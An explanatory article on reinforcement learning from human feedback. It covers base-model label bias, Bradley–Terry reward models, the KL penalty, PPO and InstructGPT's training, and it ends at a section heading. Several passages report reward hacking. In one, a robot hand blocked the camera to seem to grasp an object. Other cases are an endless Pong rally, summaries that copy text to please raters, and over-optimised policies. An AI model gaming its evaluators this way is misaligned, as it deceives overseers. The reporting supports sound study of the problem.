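# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how ChatGPT was trained, what the training optimises and how it changes the labels a model gives

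## How a language model classifies text before human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. People compare a model's answers, a separate network learns to score answers as those people would, and further training shifts the model towards answers with high scores. OpenAI used the method in 2022 for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. Researchers and companies also use such models to label text, for instance as positive or negative reviews or as abuse. We need to know how a model labels text without human feedback to tell how the feedback changes its labels.

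Suppose a moderator gives a language model this request, called a prompt: "Post: Nobody asked you, go back to your cave. Is this post abusive? Answer yes or no. Answer:". Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-3), the model computes the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer token by token. A model that has learned only to predict the next token is called a base model. Much of the early research used GPT-3. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages.

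The moderator's request is "zero-shot", meaning that it has an instruction but no worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes this from one-shot use, with a single example, and few-shot use, with as many examples as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three cases, and any examples only add text before the blank.

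In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) gave GPT-3 almost exactly the moderator's request. They showed it comments from YouTube and Reddit and asked whether each was sexist, or whether it was racist, with a yes or no answer. Half the comments were sexist or racist, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-3 scored 56% zero-shot and 67% with three examples. When the examples included sexist, racist and neutral comments together, accuracy reached 83% for racism and 85% for sexism. But two thirds of the comments behind each figure were neutral, so always answering "neither" would have scored 67%.

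### Three ways to read a label

Now take a film review, with a prompt that ends in "Sentiment:". Say the base model gives the token "positive" a probability of 0.03 and "negative" 0.01. The other 0.96 lies on everything else that might follow: a line break, "mixed", "good", the start of a sentence. To get a label, a researcher usually throws the 0.96 away and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one:

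0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75 and 0.01 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.25

The most probable label is "positive". Accuracy depends only on this label, so it would be the same if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. The label distribution consists of both probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. Researchers need it to measure how confident the model is, or to check whether its uncertainty resembles a split among human annotators. The written answer is the text the model generates, which in this case would usually be neither word. The same model and prompt can therefore give a clear label, a moderate preference or no usable answer, depending on which of the three the researcher measures.

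Rescaled scores tend to favour short labels, because the probability of a label of several tokens is the product of several numbers. Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token instead, but length still matters. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour some classes because of the length of their labels. Synonyms can also distort the scores, as Holtzman, West and colleagues described in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Probability that goes to "PC" is lost to "computer", though both may be right. In the film example, if "bad" had a probability of 0.03, the negative reading would have a total of 0.04, more than "positive", yet the rescaled score for "positive" would still be 0.75.

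Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms cannot change the result. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it cannot change the answer. With two options at 0.55 and 0.35, the outside share is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the label cannot change. In the film example, the outside share is 0.96 and the gap is 0.02, so a change cannot be ruled out.

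### Why a base model often fails to answer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token is a different objective from doing what the user asks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that if GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he attributed this to the model guessing a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. The guess is reasonable because lists of similar questions are common on the web. A question about an abusive post might just as plausibly be followed by a second post or a forum reply.

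Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model gives an answer at all. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the word "Answer" from the end of their zero-shot prompts to davinci, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model. Although each test used only 100 texts, the share of outputs they could interpret fell steeply on most of the datasets they tried.

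Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of "sexist", "racist" and "neither" comments in the prompt but no instruction, and it produced 143 different answers, including "transphobic", "hypocritical", "I'm a robot" and "lolwut". Adding one line that named the three permitted labels removed all but three stray responses and raised the share of correct labels from 65% to 71%. But the share of sexist comments that GPT-3 correctly identified fell from 79% to 50%.

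Wiegreffe and colleagues separated format from knowledge by measuring how much probability fell on the allowed answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the average was 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, and 67% when it listed the options. Adding the question raised that share by 3 points and accuracy by about 12 points. They also found that two base models, OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model curie, scored best when the prompt left the options out, while the strongest tuned models needed them. Giving a base model and a chat model the same prompt with the options listed may therefore put the base model at a disadvantage. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, note that before post-training (all training that follows next-token pretraining) became common, researchers needed examples in the prompt to get reliable classification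 from language models.

### Leanings that exist before any feedback

When the base model does answer, it already favours some labels over others. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) traced this bias to three sources.

GPT-3 over-predicts labels that are frequent in the prompt (majority label bias) and labels that appear near its end (recency bias). Recency bias can outweigh majority label bias. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. Reordering four examples raised that model's accuracy from 54% to 93%. GPT-3 also over-predicts labels that were common words in its training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the correlation between a label word's frequency on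 the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

Zhao and colleagues test for this bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and reading off the probability of each label. An unbiased classifier would give each label 50%, but with one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct the bias, they divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If GPT-3 rates a review 0.60 positive and 0.40 negative, the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to negative. They call this contextual calibration, in the sense of zeroing a kitchen scale rather than the statistical sense of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that the probabilities already contained much of the needed information and the cut-off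 between labels was in the wrong place.

Abuse detection has a worse bias, which comes from the subject matter of the text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the base model GPT-J labelled random English words as "hate" or "neutral" and showed no preference. When the random words came from a dataset of tweets collected for hate-speech research, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95, although the words formed no sentences and the dataset's two classes were nearly balanced. The "N/A" correction misses this bias because "N/A" contains none of the dataset's vocabulary. Dividing by the probabilities for random words from the dataset works better. On three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offensive language), it raised the average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 47.4 to 61.8 for GPT-3 and from 58.5 to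 71.9 for text-davinci-002. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning, so this kind of bias can survive SFT.

These effects sometimes account for nearly all of the difference between a base model and its finished version. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models in base and tuned pairs and corrected each model's lean using 100 labelled questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, with two worked examples in the prompt.

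| Test | Base | Tuned | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, yes/no) | 59.0 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 84.6 |
| COMPS (properties of things, yes/no) | 79.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 49.2 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 64.4 |
| MMLU humanities (four options) | 52.5 | 57.6 | 51.8 | 57.4 |

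On bAbI, correcting the base model's bias toward one answer shrinks the tuned model's lead from 27.6 points to 0.8. Before the correction, the base model gave the same one of its two answers to about nine questions in ten, and most of the apparent gain from tuning came from removing this bias. On the humanities questions, the base model had little bias to correct, and the tuned model kept its lead. A correction taken from one model worked on another in the same family in only about 10% of cases.

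Tuning can reduce label bias by one measure and increase it by another. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in two ways across 279 tasks and ten models. After tuning, accuracy became more even across classes, but average label probabilities often moved further from an even split. Studies of the same models can therefore reach opposite conclusions about bias if each reports only one of these measures.

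### Policy, reward and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has its own words for what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so the policy is just the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers. A reward is a single number for an answer, where higher is better. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

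KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln[new(y) / old(y)]

It is zero when nothing has changed.

Suppose the film-review model is a policy that answers "positive" with probability 0.75 and "negative" with probability 0.25, and the reward is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The average reward is 0.75. If training moves the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.10, the average reward rises to 0.90, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.75) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25), or about 0.07. If training continues to 0.99 and 0.01, the average reward rises to 0.99 and the divergence to about 0.24. The last 0.09 of reward adds more than twice as much divergence as the first 0.15. RLHF usually includes a penalty on this divergence, called the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

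The most probable label was "positive" at every stage, so an accuracy score would not change, even though the odds rose from 3:1 to 99:1. The calculation did not depend on whether the review was actually positive.

### What lies between a base model and a chat model

Most of the available evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished one, and reinforcement learning is only part of the difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues describe three stages in OpenAI's 2022 procedure: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers, fitting a reward model to people's rankings, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. If the finished model follows a labelling instruction better than the base model, SFT alone might explain the improvement. The finished model's tuning data may also have included material from the benchmark used to test it. Reif and Schwartz point out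 that the tuning data for Meta's Llama 2 chat models included a collection, roughly a fifth of which came from the benchmark they were using.

A change in labelling between OpenAI's davinci and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, could have come from any of several training steps. Ye and colleagues used the company's documentation to trace how the models were developed. The steps between these two included training on computer code, SFT, reinforcement learning and further optimisation for chat, and the documentation does not make clear what else separates the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The pair that comes closest to isolating reinforcement learning is text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because OpenAI described text-davinci-003 as an improved text-davinci-002 trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm it had used for InstructGPT. Even for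 this pair, outsiders cannot tell which tasks were in the supervised data.

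## 2017 to 2020: learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a programmer normally has to write as a formula. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but other goals are easy to recognise and hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a weighted sum of its height and other measurements. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from under an hour of a person's judgements. A good summary or a helpful answer is even harder to put into a formula.

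In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used a small number of human judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which then supplied the reward. The alternatives were to have a person demonstrate the behaviour for the machine to imitate, which is difficult when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, or to have a person score everything the machine does, which is impractical when training can take thousands of hours of experience. Others had already tried training a reward model on simpler problems, and this team made it work with deep neural networks.

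### Robots and video games

The system ran three processes at once. The agent (the program that learns) acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicted. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and marked which clip was better, or marked the pair as a tie or "can't tell". They typically took three to five seconds per pair. The reward model trained on these choices as they came in.

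Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent did better with human feedback than the same algorithm did with the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences are not reliable.

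The backflip took about 900 comparisons. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, estimated that a person had to review about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing, so there was little to gain from reducing the labour much further.

The agent could also exploit errors in the reward model. When raters stopped giving feedback early in training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to keep a rally going forever, without winning or losing the point. OpenAI describes another experiment in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it to the raters, who judged what they could see.

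### From choices to scores

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, to turn choices between two clips, or two answers, into a reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places the model in a line of work that goes back to 1927. Chess ratings use the same idea. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

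Give each answer a positive strength, and suppose that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. A network's output can be any number, including a negative one, so write each strength as e raised to a score r:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / [e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)]

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)]

The probability is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap brings it closer to 0 or 1.

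Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17.

Training changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss. Each choice of A widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model had given to B, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.69, the probability it had given to A. If 69 of 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap stays at 0.8. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose A, and does not directly measure how much better A is. A trivial flaw that every rater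 notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that only two thirds of them notice. If 69 of 100 raters preferred the label "yes" to "no" as the answer to the moderator's question about an abusive post, the fitted gap would also be 0.8.

If the raters were unanimous, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two predicted rewards grew, however large the gap became. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

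The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and both answers may be terrible. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect in some way. Researchers fix the zero point by convention, for instance by setting the average score to zero.

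The comparisons do determine the size of the gap between the two scores, since doubling both scores would widen it to 1.6 and raise the prediction to 83%. Once the scores are used as rewards, however, their scale matters only relative to the other terms in the training objective. Multiplying every reward and the KL penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, which include that a single score determines preferences, that preferences are transitive and that it makes no difference which rater is choosing. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. If two groups of raters have opposite tastes, the model fits one score somewhere between them. Statisticians developed the theory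 mostly for a set of competitors who play each other repeatedly, whereas a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts with a single network. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the older results do not carry over directly to this use.

### The first language models trained on comparisons

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Raters saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The loss extends the formula above to four options. The probability of each option is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but raters' standards drifted as the model's output changed.

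In two of the tasks, the model had to continue passages from novels in a given style, either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. After training with 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the new model's text to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. The team also trained a policy whose reward was a sentiment classifier fitted to Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the policy that had learned from human choices to this one 77% of the time. Both policies were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from the reward.

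The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 comparisons each. The table gives the percentage of texts for which raters preferred the feedback model's summary to the alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without feedback | 96 | 91 |
| GPT-2 after SFT on reference summaries | 97 | 80 |
| Reference summaries by people | 96 | 84 |
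| First three sentences of the text | 45 | 40 |

The first row isolates the effect of human feedback unusually well because this model went straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, without SFT on summaries. The last row shows what went wrong. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries were copied this way. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a rater can quickly approve a copied sentence as accurate. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts, 26 of the feedback model's were accurate, against 8 of the SFT model's. But the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better, and they agreed with the raters' choice among four options less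 than half the time.

### The KL penalty and a sign error

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score of each answer y:

R = r − β × ln[new(y) / old(y)]

On average, the logarithm equals the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much that divergence reduces the reward. For news articles, the team used a β of 0.1. If training made a summary 20 times as likely, its reward would fall by 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, about a third of a standard deviation of the scores.

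*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) had already used such a penalty to keep a melody-writing network close to what it had learned from real music, while rules of music theory supplied the reward. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for rewards learned from raters. The penalty keeps the policy's text varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. In the style tasks, raters judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. When the team trained against the sentiment classifier without the penalty, the policy wrote the same gibberish after every passage, with phrases such as "easily easily easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive.

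A programming error then showed that the penalty preserves only fluency. While changing the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training moved the model towards text with the lowest predicted ratings. Such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line.

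### Better raters, better summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models and supervised the raters much more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, because checking quality during training had been hard in the earlier project. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company paid about 80 contractors by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. On one subset of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement probably reflects the difficulty of the task.

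Stiennon and colleagues began with SFT on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already put imitation before preference training in video games. After SFT, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a reward model to comparisons between pairs of summaries and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They trained the policy with PPO and a β of 0.05.

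Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for the greater length of its summaries. This larger model also wrote good summaries of news articles, on which it had received no feedback. They were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on reference summaries of news.

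The reward model's scores reflected a summary's content as well as its length. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was weaker on edits that improved a summary by shortening it, favouring the better version in 63% of cases, compared with 76% for human evaluators. It was also reliable only within limits, because optimising the policy too far for high scores eventually made the summaries worse.

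The SFT and feedback models of the same size share a starting point, so the difference between them comes from the preference stage. That stage also used thousands of hours of raters' work that the SFT model did not get. A fair test would have used the same hours to write excellent summaries for the SFT model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues did not run it because of the cost. The reference summaries, which came from Reddit users, were also a modest standard. Raters gave them full marks for overall quality 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger feedback model.

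By 2020, OpenAI's researchers had evidence that learning from human comparisons could beat imitating reference texts on one narrow task, summarising short English posts. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers expected the method to help most where good examples are expensive to write, and suggested trying it on tasks such as dialogue and question answering.

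## 2022: the training of InstructGPT and ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to whatever its customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues took GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), trained each on human-written answers and then on human preferences, and called the results InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as raters.

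Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's website to try an earlier version of InstructGPT, which had been trained by SFT alone. Raters had to write prompts for training that earlier version, because people rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The team took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, filtered out personal information and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. At least 96% of the data was in English.

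| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | From customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### From a written answer to a score

One of the paper's example prompts asks the model to rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10, and explain the rating. Suppose the text is "Great, another Monday."

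In the SFT stage, a rater might write, "9. Nobody is this pleased about a Monday." GPT-3 then trains on this answer as it did on web pages, by predicting each token from the ones before it. This raises the probability of "9" after this prompt, and of each word that follows. The 9 is one person's opinion. Another rater might have written 6, but the model can learn that only if the data includes a second answer.

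The reward model was trained on raters' rankings of several answers to the same prompt, most of them generated by SFT models. Suppose the prompt asks for a rating of a text and an explanation. Answer A gives an 8 and a reason, B gives an 8 with no reason, C gives a wrong rating of 2 with a fluent explanation, and D asks for another text to rate. One rater might rank them A, B, C, D, while another might put C above B because the prompt asked for an explanation. The reward model's loss uses only the ranking, so a wrong rating and a missing explanation both appear in the data simply as a worse answer. Raters also gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it denigrated a protected group, but the loss doesn't use these.

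Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36. For each pair, the loss is the one that follows from the Bradley–Terry model, and the team averaged it over all the pairs from a prompt:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the answer the rater preferred, r_l is the score of the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.6, the order is right and the average loss is 0.29. The pair A and B contributes the most (0.44) because their scores are closest, and the pair A and D contributes the least (0.12). If all four scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

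Because of the averaging, a prompt with 36 pairs counts as much as a prompt with six. The team also kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. When they shuffled the pairs into a single dataset, each answer appeared in several steps, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. The instructions encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as tied, but the team dropped tied pairs from training, so the reward model was never directly trained to score two answers as equally good.

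The team used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters was less stable to train and would have required far more compute in the next stage. For what Ouyang and colleagues call mostly historical reasons, the reward model started from a GPT-3 model tuned on public datasets, including MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Starting from an ordinary GPT-3 or SFT model gave similar results. After training the reward model, the team shifted all its scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero.

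### The full objective

The last stage needs no more work from raters. The policy writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy to increase this quantity:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β × ln( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × E[ ln π_φ(z) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- E is an average, in the first term over prompts and answers and in the second over pretraining texts.
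- x is a prompt, and y is the answer that the policy generates for it.
- π_φ is the policy, and φ stands for its parameters, which are the only ones this objective changes. π_φ(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x.
- π_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which the policy started.
- r_θ is the reward model's score, and θ stands for its parameters, now fixed.
- β is the weight of the KL penalty, which the team set at 0.02.
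- z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and π_φ(z) is the probability that the policy gives it.
- γ is the weight of this pretraining term, which the team set at 27.8.

The first average is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in OpenAI's work on summaries. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into a sum with one part per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty at token t as approximately

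β × [ ln π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_SFT(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where y_t is the token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. If the SFT model gave "8" a probability of 0.30 and the policy now gives it 0.45, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × ln 1.5 = 0.008. A token that has become less likely since SFT brings a small bonus, but the average over the policy's own answers is never below zero. At this β, an answer of 50 tokens loses one point of reward if each token has become 2.7 times as likely.

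The reward model scores an answer only at the end. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation system with open models. In one example summary, the final token has a score of 4.50, and the reward at every other token consists only of its KL penalty. The reward model learned to score only at the marker that ends an answer, so an answer cut off before that marker has no valid score and receives a fixed reward of −1 instead.

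The second average keeps the policy good at GPT-3's original task, predicting web text. The team used eight times as many pretraining texts as generated answers. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term. The paper also tests versions without it, where γ is zero and PPO optimises only the reward and the KL penalty.

### How PPO changes the policy

A single score for a whole answer gives little indication of which tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value function, which predicts at each point in an answer how much reward is still to come. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starting from a copy of the reward model became the standard choice.

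Suppose the value function predicts 0.6 before the policy writes its sarcasm rating and 0.9 after it has written "8". The rating improved the outlook by 0.3. After the penalty of 0.008, the surprise at this token is 0.29. In general,

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

where r_t is the reward at token t, V_t is the prediction before the token and V_(t+1) the prediction after it. The predictions can be wrong, so PPO also counts surprises later in the answer, with weights that shrink with distance:

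A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

A_t is the advantage, an estimate of how much better this token made the outcome than the value function had predicted. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If the finished answer scores higher than the value function predicted after the "8", some of the extra reward is credited to the "8", and its advantage might be 0.4. The value function is trained to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

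PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The difficulty is that the advantages describe answers written by the policy as it was a moment ago. If one batch of answers moves the policy a long way, the estimates no longer apply to it. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deals with this by limiting how much a change can gain. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

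min[ ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If "8" had a probability of 0.45 when the policy wrote it and an advantage of 0.4, raising the probability to 0.54 (ρ = 1.2) brings the expression to 0.48. Raising it further doesn't increase the expression, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a token with an advantage of −0.4, the gain stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times what it was. The minimum matters when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. If the second token has become 1.5 times as likely, the expression is −0.6 rather than the clipped −0.48, and the gradient still acts to lower the token's probability.

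Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of answers. That reference version changes with each batch. InstructGPT's training used about 500 batches of 512 answers, roughly eight answers to each prompt, so many small permitted changes could add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits the total change by always comparing the policy with the SFT model.

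Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of limiting how much the policy changed between updates. They tested them on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74, and training with no limit averaged −0.39.

Even with both limits, PPO can raise its objective while the text gets worse. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and the total reward after the penalty was higher than in their other runs. But GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The models had started to leave out the spaces between words.

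### What the raters preferred

On prompts from new customers, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The prompts suited InstructGPT because customers had written them for an earlier version of it, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation needed to pretrain GPT-3.

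InstructGPT also made up fewer facts. In tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

All of these comparisons are with the base model, so they combine the effects of SFT and preference training. To separate the two, Ouyang and colleagues compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with an SFT model of the same size, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. This comparison does not exactly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the SFT model had gone through the example answers 16 times, whereas InstructGPT's PPO stage started from another SFT model that had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The team also chose the comparison model by its reward-model score, so the preference data had already influenced the choice.

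InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but human evaluators found a smaller improvement than an automatic marker did. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the automatic marker rated 25% of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers both true and informative, 27% of the SFT model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. Two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the improvement, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

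Two raters chose the same answer about 73% of the time. To test how well the reward model captured raters' preferences, the team split the raters into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. Raters who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, though both groups came from the same two contracting companies.

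### The alignment tax

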